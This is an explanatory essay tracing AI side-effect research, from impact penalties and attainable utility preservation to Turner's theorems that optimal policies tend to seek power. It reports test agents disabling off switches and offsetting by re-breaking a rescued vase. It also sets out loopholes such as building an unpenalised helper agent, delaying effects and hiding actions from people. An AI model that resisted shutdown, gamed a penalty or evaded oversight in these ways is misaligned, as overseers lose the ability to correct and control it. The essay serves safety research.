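# How research on AI side effects led to the power-seeking theorems

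## Side effects, reward and the idea of penalising impact

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an artificial agent's action changes the world, or changes what the agent could do afterwards. AI safety researchers proposed several in the 2010s. The score would be subtracted from the agent's reward, which should lead the agent to complete its task without doing damage along the way. Between 2018 and 2022 Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, developed one such measure with colleagues, and a quantity in its formula became the basis of a set of theorems about power. According to the theorems, for most goals an agent could have, optimal behaviour keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Writers on AI risk used them as mathematical support for their case. Work on impact measures meanwhile largely stopped, and Turner later judged a central post about the theorems practically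 irrelevant to aligning AI.

The penalties and the theorems both use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

### States, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, rules for moving between states, and a reward for each state. For example, a robot might have to cross a room to a door, with a vase standing on the direct route. Each state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The robot can step in any direction or stay put. Stepping into the vase breaks it, and no action mends it. "Markov" means that what can happen next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The designer chooses the reward function, for example 1 for reaching the door, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else.

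A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The discount rate, a number γ between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count when comparing policies. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the direct route through the vase takes three steps and the detour around it takes five. Then the direct route is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and the detour 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The optimal policy is the one that collects the most discounted reward, so here it goes through the vase. Raising γ to 0.99 narrows the gap to 0.97 against 0.95, but the direct route is still worth more.

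That 0.73 is the optimal value of the starting state, also called attainable utility, which is the most reward an agent could collect for a given goal from its current state. It depends on the state, so one step from the door it is 0.9. It also depends on the goal. If the reward function instead gives 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, the optimal value starts high and drops to zero when the vase breaks. The same accident can therefore reduce attainable utility to zero for one goal without changing it for another.

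### Why the reward leaves out the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, the first of which is avoiding negative side effects. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward function does not cover the vase, breaking it does not lower the robot's reward. A designer who foresees this can subtract reward for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task.

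Household machines can cause side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

Amodei and colleagues thought side effects were worth tackling in general rather than task by task, because many tasks share the same ones. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the status quo partly reflects what people want. The case for penalising change depends on that expectation, because the penalty would protect nothing if the status quo were no better than a random arrangement.

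One of their suggestions was to penalise any change to the environment. In the notation of later papers, the agent receives r − β·d at each step, where r is the task reward, d measures the change and β sets the weight of the penalty. In the room above, the two routes differ by about 0.14 in reward, so the robot goes around the vase if the total penalty for breaking it is larger than that. Unlike a ban, a penalty still allows a change when the reward is high enough. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast the vase with an omelette. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against ever doing anything irreversible would forbid it however high the reward. A penalty of the right size would keep the robot from breaking the vase but still let it break the eggs.

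### Change compared with what

The method now depends on the definition of d, which Krakovna and colleagues split into two choices. The baseline is the state that the designer compares with the present state of the world. The deviation measure quantifies how far apart the two states are.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered machines far more capable than a box-moving robot, such as a system that filters spam by shutting down the internet. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the impact penalty and μ its weight. They put a ceiling on u but not on R, so that success at the task cannot outweigh unlimited disruption. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To compare that world with the actual one, they propose choosing millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and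 the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and predicting how probable each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off. R is the largest gap between the two probabilities. They hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of these variables. Because R is based on predictions, large effects that nobody could have foreseen should not count. For example, an AI might make breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to swing a close election. In another version, R measures how much turning the AI on changes the expected score of any of a large set of utility functions, which is close to Turner's later measure.

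Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they acknowledged that the penalty weight μ is hard to set. A designer who starts with a huge μ and gradually lowers it might go in a single step from an AI that does nothing to one that does something dangerous. Even the news that the AI had acted at all might change the world too much. The penalty also counts good effects, so it would stop a low-impact AI from aiming a laser at an incoming asteroid. To get around this, they devised a scheme in which two AIs each supply one coordinate for the laser, each acting as if the other were off.

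Krakovna and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, inside MDPs, and measured impact by which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of one state from another is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot; with discounting, it shrinks with the number of steps. Earlier work had penalised losing access to the baseline state itself. That penalty hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, so after one broken vase the other ninety-nine are free. Relative reachability, the measure from the first version of their paper, takes every state s, works out how much less reachable it is from the current state than from the baseline, counts gains as zero, and averages over all |S| states:

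d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and there is one vase, which makes twenty states. Breaking the vase cuts off the ten states in which it is whole, so d is 0.5. With two vases there are forty states, and breaking one gives 0.5 while breaking both gives 0.75. The measure therefore rises with extra damage, but each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before.

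One puzzle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid environments for safety research, shows the difference in practice. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it retrievable. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the older penalty therefore penalised both equally and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while relative reachability scored close to 1.

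The choice of baseline matters mainly when the environment changes on its own. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is held responsible for every change, whatever caused it. Amodei and colleagues had warned that such an agent would try to prevent changes made by other people as well as its own. Krakovna and colleagues built a test case set in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent using relative reachability with the starting state as baseline took the dish off the belt. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

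The obvious fix is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This causes a problem when the vase is on the belt, will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised at every later step that the vase stays intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It disappeared in a variant that ignored discounting and penalised only losses, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset.

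In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) moved the comparison forward to each step, measuring the agent's action against doing nothing at that moment. Lifting the vase is then penalised once, in the same step that earns the reward, and leaving it alone afterwards adds no penalty. A vase that the agent sets down on a belt is still whole one step later, so the calculation has to project the later outcomes of both acting and doing nothing to detect the breakage. With that correction, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline avoided offsetting.

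It is still hard to define "doing nothing". Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse possibility in a similar case, where the least disruptive action might be for the agent to take its hands off the wheel. Wainwright and Eckersley regarded the choice of baseline for training as an unsolved problem.

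All these results come from grids small enough for a program to track reachability between every pair of states, with a perfect simulator to show what would happen if the agent did nothing. The failures tell us more than the successes because Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for every penalty in every environment, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the best. A penalty that scored 0 had therefore failed at every strength they tried.

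In another of their tests, which anticipated the theorems, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents using versions of relative reachability that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can reach nothing, so an agent that stays on has lost no options by comparison. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation.

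Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's influence, meaning what it could do next, instead of the damage it causes. Such a penalty was meant to stop a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no use for the water there. They considered measuring influence by empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future, but recognised that it was unsuitable for two reasons. A button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, even though pressing it would have a huge effect. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

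### Instrumental convergence

An agent may disable its off switch without valuing its own survival. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. These include self-improvement, protecting their goals from modification, self-protection and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of the accompanying lecture, used a chess robot as the example. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so by its own scoring, any action that lets someone turn it off is very bad. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess.

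*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, because most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

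The thesis came with exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or forgo more intelligence if it has access to good advice. An agent whose rivals have already taken the available resources may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offered a proof, and the exceptions show why one would be useful. "Almost any goal" and "a wide range" have no precise meaning until someone specifies how to count goals and in what kind of environment.

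*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was an early attempt at the mathematics. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. The agent has resources that make more actions possible, and some actions replenish them. Its utility is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and it always picks the best feasible plan. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, such as the one where people live. If it can extract resources there without a lasting loss of resources, and the extracted resources allow a better result elsewhere than any plan without them, every optimal plan includes some extraction from that region. Caring a little about the region does not prevent this if the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there.

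They illustrated this with regions made of bits. The agent's score rises with the number of ones. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to flip another bit. If there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it is indifferent to. A region it does care about also changes almost completely, because the agent flips or burns all or all but one of the zeros there.

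Benson-Tilsen and Soares remarked that the theorems are not difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The results follow mostly from the assumptions. The agent is a perfect maximiser that stands outside the world it acts on, so the modeller has to add even its destruction as a special case. The model also specifies in advance what counts as a resource, and the main theorem applies only to goals that more resources would serve. The model gives no way to tell, from the layout of an environment alone, what would serve as a resource or for what share of possible goals.

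## Attainable utility preservation: the method, its tests and its abandonment

In a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner started from Omohundro's list of drives and hoped to neutralise three of them (self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources) with a single penalty. Earlier measures were based on what an action does to the world, through variables such as air pressure or through the states an agent can still reach. Turner instead defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Painting one car pink has little impact because the painter can still do almost anything else afterwards, whereas covering the universe with pink cars has a large impact because it uses up the resources every other goal would have needed.

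An agent's actions can reduce or increase its ability to pursue other goals. Spending resources on one goal leaves less for the others, while collecting energy or computing power helps with nearly all of them. The second case is Bostrom's instrumental convergence, so a penalty on changes in ability also applies to the behaviour that worried Omohundro. Turner proved a small theorem that an agent cannot change how well it could pursue its own goal without changing how well it could pursue at least one other. If the penalty covers every goal, every useful action therefore incurs some penalty.

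The first version covered every goal that a computer could score on a scale from 0 to 1. To set a unit of impact, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. Running the device counts as one unit, and the designer gives the agent a budget of units. The penalty for an action is its impact divided by this budget. Since no plan can earn more than 1, the agent never takes an action whose penalty is above 1. If a person is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would leave it able to achieve many goals, while doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any. Turner proved that the agent accepts shutdown whenever the penalty for that difference exceeds what it could gain by staying on.

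Turner tested the idea in seven small grids. In one, a dog walks back and forth across the agent's path. The agent judged each step by what would happen if it then stopped, and stopping in front of the dog would have caused a collision, so it held back until near the end of its plan. Turner thought relative reachability would pass every test except the one with an off switch. He relayed a complaint that such tests were like using noughts and crosses to demonstrate a machine's general intelligence, but he still took the results as support for his premises.

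### The penalised reward

Turner and colleagues then cut the idea down to something a program could compute. The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · ( Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| ) / ( Σ Q_i(s, no-op) )

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and the no-op is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally for goal i. The first sum adds up how far these values after the action differ from their values after the no-op. The second sum, the scale term, is the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a share of that ability, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect it. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Turner and colleagues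 read it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

In the robot and vase example, suppose the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.8. There are two auxiliary goals, polishing the ornaments in the room and watering a plant by the door. If the robot does nothing just before the collision, it could still collect 5 for the first goal and 4 for the second. If it breaks the vase, it has less to polish, so the values become 2 and 4. The penalty is (3 + 0)/(5 + 4), or 1/3. The direct route is now worth 1 − λ/3, while the detour is still worth 0.8, assuming its steps change neither value. The two routes are equal at λ = 0.6, and above that the robot takes the detour, even though the designer never specified that breaking vases is bad.

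The formula penalises gains as well as losses because, in Krakovna's tests, agents penalised only for losses had disabled the off switch. Suppose doing nothing leads towards shutdown and leaves both values at 1, while disabling the switch raises them to 5 and 4. The penalty is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, which at λ = 0.6 subtracts 2.1 from the robot's reward, more than the whole task is worth. The designers need an agent that remains able to do what they want and that they can still correct.

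The argument for the method relies on designers being able to correct a flawed reward function. Turner and colleagues treated reward design as a game played over several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in the first round does little harm, but if it wrecks expensive machinery, the better reward function comes too late. Nobody knows the correct reward function in the first round, but damage that leaves the agent unable to pursue it probably leaves the agent unable to pursue many others as well. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals should therefore often stay able to pursue the correct one. Turner and colleagues tested this hypothesis by generating the auxiliary goals at random.

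### Five small grids

In each of the five test grids, the agent had at most 20 turns, and on each turn it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, in a score it did not observe. The side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

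The agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so they carried no information about crates or people. λ was 0.67 and the discount rate 0.996. One version learned purely by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. Another used those learned values and a perfect simulator to plan nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues compared both versions with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent with no penalty. They also changed the planning version's design choices one at a time.

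| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, trial and error only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Planning AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
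| Planning AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Planning AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

In the off-switch grid, a pass means that the agent left the switch alone and never reached its goal, because it could not do both. The trial-and-error agent failed there because Q_i(s, no-op) assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then acts optimally for goal i. For most goals, acting optimally means disabling the switch at the next opportunity. The agent was therefore comparing disabling the switch now with disabling it slightly later, and found hardly any difference. With a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the difference is 1 before scaling. The difference between staying on for good and being off is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate used here. The planning agent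 avoided this problem by comparing the action followed by several steps of inaction with inaction throughout.

The scale term also has an odd effect on finishing the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore the agent's entire ability divided by itself, or 1, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished. The trial-and-error agent left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no setting made it both finish the task and leave the switch alone.

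Random goals worked well. Five were enough in the crate grid, even though a randomly drawn goal is very unlikely to resemble "have no side effects". Turner and colleagues concluded that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. However, the tests do not show that AUP's goals protect against side effects better than relative reachability's list of states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five grids if it used their step-by-step baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The advantage they claimed for AUP was that it takes less computation, since it needs only one value function per auxiliary goal rather than a value for every pair of states.

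### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a suite of environments built by Wainwright and Eckersley. A SafeLife level has billions of states, compared with dozens in each of the earlier grids. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It is rewarded for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones, but the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

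With that many states, an agent could never learn the value of a reward function that gives each state its own random number. Turner and colleagues therefore let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then another 3.9 million training on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula was simpler than before, with an average over auxiliary goals and no scale term.

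The experiments compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms with no penalty, and with a naive agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. On the easiest building task, AUP's side effects were 27.8% of PPO's, and it came to earn more reward than PPO. In the most chaotic task, where sources kept producing living cells at random, AUP earned 111% of PPO's reward, and its side effects were 39% of PPO's. The naive agent usually earned nothing in that task because its penalty also counted changes it hadn't caused.

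AUP did less well on the other two tasks. It caused three-quarters as many side effects as PPO on the task of removing red cells, and 63% as many on a building task with more green cells, where it also earned less reward than PPO. The naive penalty did better on side effects in both tasks. This is partly an artefact, because in a static world a penalty on any change from the starting state is close to the side-effect score. A second way of generating the auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the picture without the autoencoder, did well on the chaotic task but achieved little elsewhere.

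The method was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above that it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, usually eight. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but AUP's worst setting still caused fewer than PPO even when every episode took place in a new level. They suspected that the penalty also guided the agent towards the task, because AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty was switched on.

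It is surprising that a single random goal worked at all. Turner and colleagues thought that wrecking a pattern lowers attainable utility for many goals, so measuring any one of them will probably detect the damage. *Towards a New Impact Measure* already contained a more general guess that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters because they all depend on power. If so, the designer could use one trivial goal, such as a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on.

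SafeLife gave no evidence about shutdown because its four tasks contained no off switch. Its agents also compared outcomes only one step ahead, as did the trial-and-error agent that disabled the switch in the small grid. The experimental support for Turner's hope of neutralising self-protection still came from tiny grids and an agent with a perfect simulator.

### Where the penalty could fail

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the formula depends on a no-op action, which some environments lack. Turner later argued that this was a minor problem, since even a randomly chosen action could serve as the baseline if it did not systematically help the agent. The length of the comparison is a bigger problem. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, a single step of inaction changes almost nothing, so the agent receives almost no penalty for stopping them. Looking further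 ahead helps, but it requires a good model of the world and a decision about how far to look. *Towards a New Impact Measure* listed a related way to evade the penalty, which is to delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. Splitting one big action into many small ones does not help the agent, because the penalties for the parts always add up to at least the penalty for the whole.

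Other tricks on the 2018 list included acting early to soften a later penalty and hiding from people anything that might make them react. Turner's remedy was to check that each action advances the task more than doing nothing would. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to do anything else, so a step that does not help make paperclips is probably meant to manipulate the penalty. The check works best when actions are very fine-grained, because a coarse action such as "go to the shop and buy food" could hide many such steps.

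Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed a low-impact agent with Levinstein in 2017, found a loophole in the penalty that proved harder to close. *Appendix*, one of a group of his posts from early 2020, explained that AUP measures what one particular agent could achieve. If that agent builds a second one to pursue its task, the second agent's abilities are not counted. The helper can become very powerful while keeping the first agent's measured abilities unchanged, so there is no penalty. Armstrong argued that the problem affected relative measures of the kind Krakovna used as well as Turner's, and that it arose with more than one baseline. None of the experiments had run into it because only a capable agent could build such a helper without changing the measurement in the process. Turner replied in the comments that the gap between measured and actual power was "the primary remaining open challenge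 in impact measurement".

Turner proposed to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. He reasoned that an agent wants power because power helps with its goal, so it could not gain useful power without being penalised. Armstrong answered that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could still keep its measured ability down, and Turner basically agreed. Unlike the old version, the new one also did not penalise a robot for breaking a vase it had no use for, because the robot remained just as able to earn its own reward.

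The safe value of λ depends on the environment and on how capable the agent is. Turner's plan from 2018 onwards was to begin with a very small impact budget and enlarge it slowly until the agent became useful. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, warned that people would be tempted to keep enlarging it. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner agreed, but said he saw no other way to find the lowest workable setting without building in human values. In 2020 he argued that the procedure would be safe if every catastrophic plan drew at least ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan the designers would accept. The agent would then become useful long before it became dangerous, and the designers could stop enlarging the budget once it was useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that the two points might be only one step apart, a possibility that Turner's condition rules out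 by assumption.

The more capable an agent is, the harder it is to decide which effects the measure should register. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent may cause distant changes that never show up in its own auxiliary values. A contributor to an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, pointed out that the measure can't be limited to what people can perceive, since poisonous gas in a room matters whether or not anyone notices it. But a measure that registers everything will be swamped by changes nobody cares about. The contributor suspected that no measure could be both useful and free of human values, but thought this tolerable as long as designing one was easier than teaching a machine human values in general. One option was to choose auxiliary goals that sample what people care about. Another was to infer preferences from the starting state.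 If a room is full of unbroken vases, for example, people have presumably been taking care not to break them.

These objections all assume that designers use the penalty. Turner and colleagues warned in the SafeLife paper's broader impact statement that developers may cut corners on safety to stay competitive where AUP lowers performance. The overhead was modest in their own experiments, where AUP took 8 hours of GPU time per trial and PPO took 6. But a small overhead only reduces the incentive to cut corners. Turner wrote in 2020 that if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to set the penalty too loosely, or to discard it, would undo everyone else's caution. A strict penalty would also prevent a well-behaved agent from gaining the power it might need to stop a dangerous one. I know of no change to the formula that would help with this.

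### How the work stopped

By 2020, Turner was much less confident in AUP. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he had expected it to become easier to apply as agents grew more capable, and to be fully robust before they reached human level. When he finished a series of posts on impact that year, he put the chance that any simple formula exists for avoiding catastrophe at 25%. He was much more hopeful about weaker systems, and gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for an extremely wide class of real tasks. He was no longer very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and mainly valued the research for what it had taught him about power and instrumental convergence.

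Two years later, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can. He was still pleased that preserving the ability to pursue one random objective had produced cautious behaviour in complicated environments. But he wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and that he had continued partly because he was comfortable proving theorems on well-defined problems.

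He said he had no specific new objection to the older approaches to alignment, including AUP, but felt worse about them after becoming more hopeful about a different one. He guessed that he had been clinging to the thought that AUP could work, and could let go of it once he had another reason for hope. His verdict is therefore weaker evidence against AUP than the helper-agent problem, which he had accepted two years before. In the comments, Victoria Krakovna, whose relative reachability method had been AUP's main rival, agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", where deconfusion means getting clear about a muddled concept. She had also moved on from them, though she still thought research on power-seeking was worthwhile.

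### Uses in 2025 and 2026

After its two leading researchers left, side-effects research shrank to a source that other papers cite or borrow from. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions it to distinguish its own reference point, a baseline for judging how badly an agent has performed, from the baselines that older papers used to constrain what the agent does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which is about language-model agents that operate software, treats side-effect avoidance as the reinforcement-learning ancestor of its topic. The problem persists in these agents. The paper cites Li (2026), which found that when the outcome of a first attempt was still pending or a request had arrived twice, frontier agents repeated an operation that changes stored data in 56% to 74% of episodes. Giving requests keys that let the receiving system recognise repeats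 cut one such rate from 28% to 4% without penalising the agent.

A few papers still use parts of AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the step-by-step comparison with doing nothing, but penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reuses the AUP penalty to oversee language-model agents.

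The most ambitious reuse of AUP is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact objective extends AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. Turner's formula trades task reward against impact at a rate of λ, whereas Nayebi's agent may not accept extra impact for any amount of task reward. Keeping the off switch accessible also no longer depends on the impact penalty, because it is a separate objective with a higher priority.

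*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about AI systems that look after someone else, identifies a limitation AUP had from the start, which is that it protects the agent's own options. Turner deliberately chose these in 2018 as a stand-in for what people can achieve, because human abilities were too complicated to put into a formula. The 2026 paper's method instead first rules out actions that would harm the person in the agent's care, and the agent then chooses among the rest.

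## From measuring impact to defining power

AUP worked with random auxiliary goals, but nobody had explained why goals that carried no information about crates or vases should protect those objects. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Turner recalled that he had no formal answer when he wrote the first AUP paper, only an intuition that abilities go together. An agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and an agent that gets faster can pursue most goals better. To find an explanation, he worked through very small MDPs and looked at what AUP would do in each. He came to think that the answer would also explain instrumental convergence. If one action raises attainable utility for many goals at once, agents with any of those goals have a reason to take it.

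### Impact and catastrophe

Turner developed these ideas in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts written under his online name and finished in 2020. The first part applies his 2018 idea of impact to everyday life: an event is a big deal to someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can reach would alter the world enormously but affect no one. The same event can also matter to one agent and not to another. Beings who cared only about hoarding pebbles would be devastated to lose one but unmoved by human suffering.

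Turner conceded that this was a tautology. He thought it worth stating because almost everyone who had written about impact started with changes to the world, such as broken vases, and did not ask whether an AI would leave people able to get what they want.

The second part puts several agents in the same world, where one agent's gain in ability can be another's loss. In one of Turner's drawings, a robot that makes paperclips punches a robot that makes staples because each is in the other's way, not because they hate each other. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a post in this part of the series, generalises from such cases to this conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking ..." A goal counts as aligned here if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future, does what people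 want.

"Tend to" allows for exceptions. A goal whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that valued hurting people for its own sake would be catastrophic even if it had no incentive to seek power. In a short talk in June 2020, TurnTrout worded the conjecture differently: if an agent with unaligned goals causes a catastrophe, it does so because it seeks power. This version leaves out how common such catastrophes would be. Taken literally, it is also false, because the agent that values harm is a counterexample.

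Turner wanted the conjecture to explain why an agent optimising the wrong goal might kill everyone. Under Goodhart's law, an agent optimising a stand-in for the true goal will do poorly on the true goal, but Turner said on AXRP that he had not seen why the result would be that bad rather than only a little bad. Power-seeking offered a reason, because an agent whose goal is slightly wrong has much the same use for energy, materials and freedom from correction as one whose goal is badly wrong.

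The first theorems about power appeared earlier in the series than the conjecture, in a post that Turner wrote with Logan Smith. They supported only the claim that optimal policies often seek power, and didn't cover whether an agent that seeks power harms anyone else.

### The formula

AUP compares attainable utilities after an action with those after doing nothing. POWER averages attainable utility over a distribution of goals, which gives one number for each state and involves no comparison.

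The AUP penalty and POWER are closely related. The 30 random goals in Turner's small grids came from the same distribution that he used to illustrate POWER. Averaging their attainable utilities would, after some rescaling, roughly estimate a state's POWER. But the AUP penalty adds up the absolute changes in attainable utility, so gains and losses do not cancel. Suppose an action lowers attainable utility from 5 to 4 for one goal and raises it from 4 to 5 for another. AUP counts a total change of 2, but the average stays at 4.5, so an agent can incur a penalty without gaining or losing any POWER.

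*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) took the idea of averaging from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is a form of power because it helps with so many things, though it would be little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. The paper's definition therefore counts as a resource whatever raises the average utility the agent can attain from its current state. It doesn't need a list of resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to build into their model.

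A plain average of optimal value has two defects, which the full definition corrects:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for a reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution. Optimal value includes R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't control, so the formula subtracts it. Optimal value also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent counts more and more future reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns the total into an average per step. Dividing by γ corrects for the discount on the first remaining reward, which is one step away.

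For example, an agent might be in a state it can never leave, with a reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 0.5/0.1, or 5. Subtracting the average reward for the first step leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the average optimal value is 50, but POWER is still 0.5.

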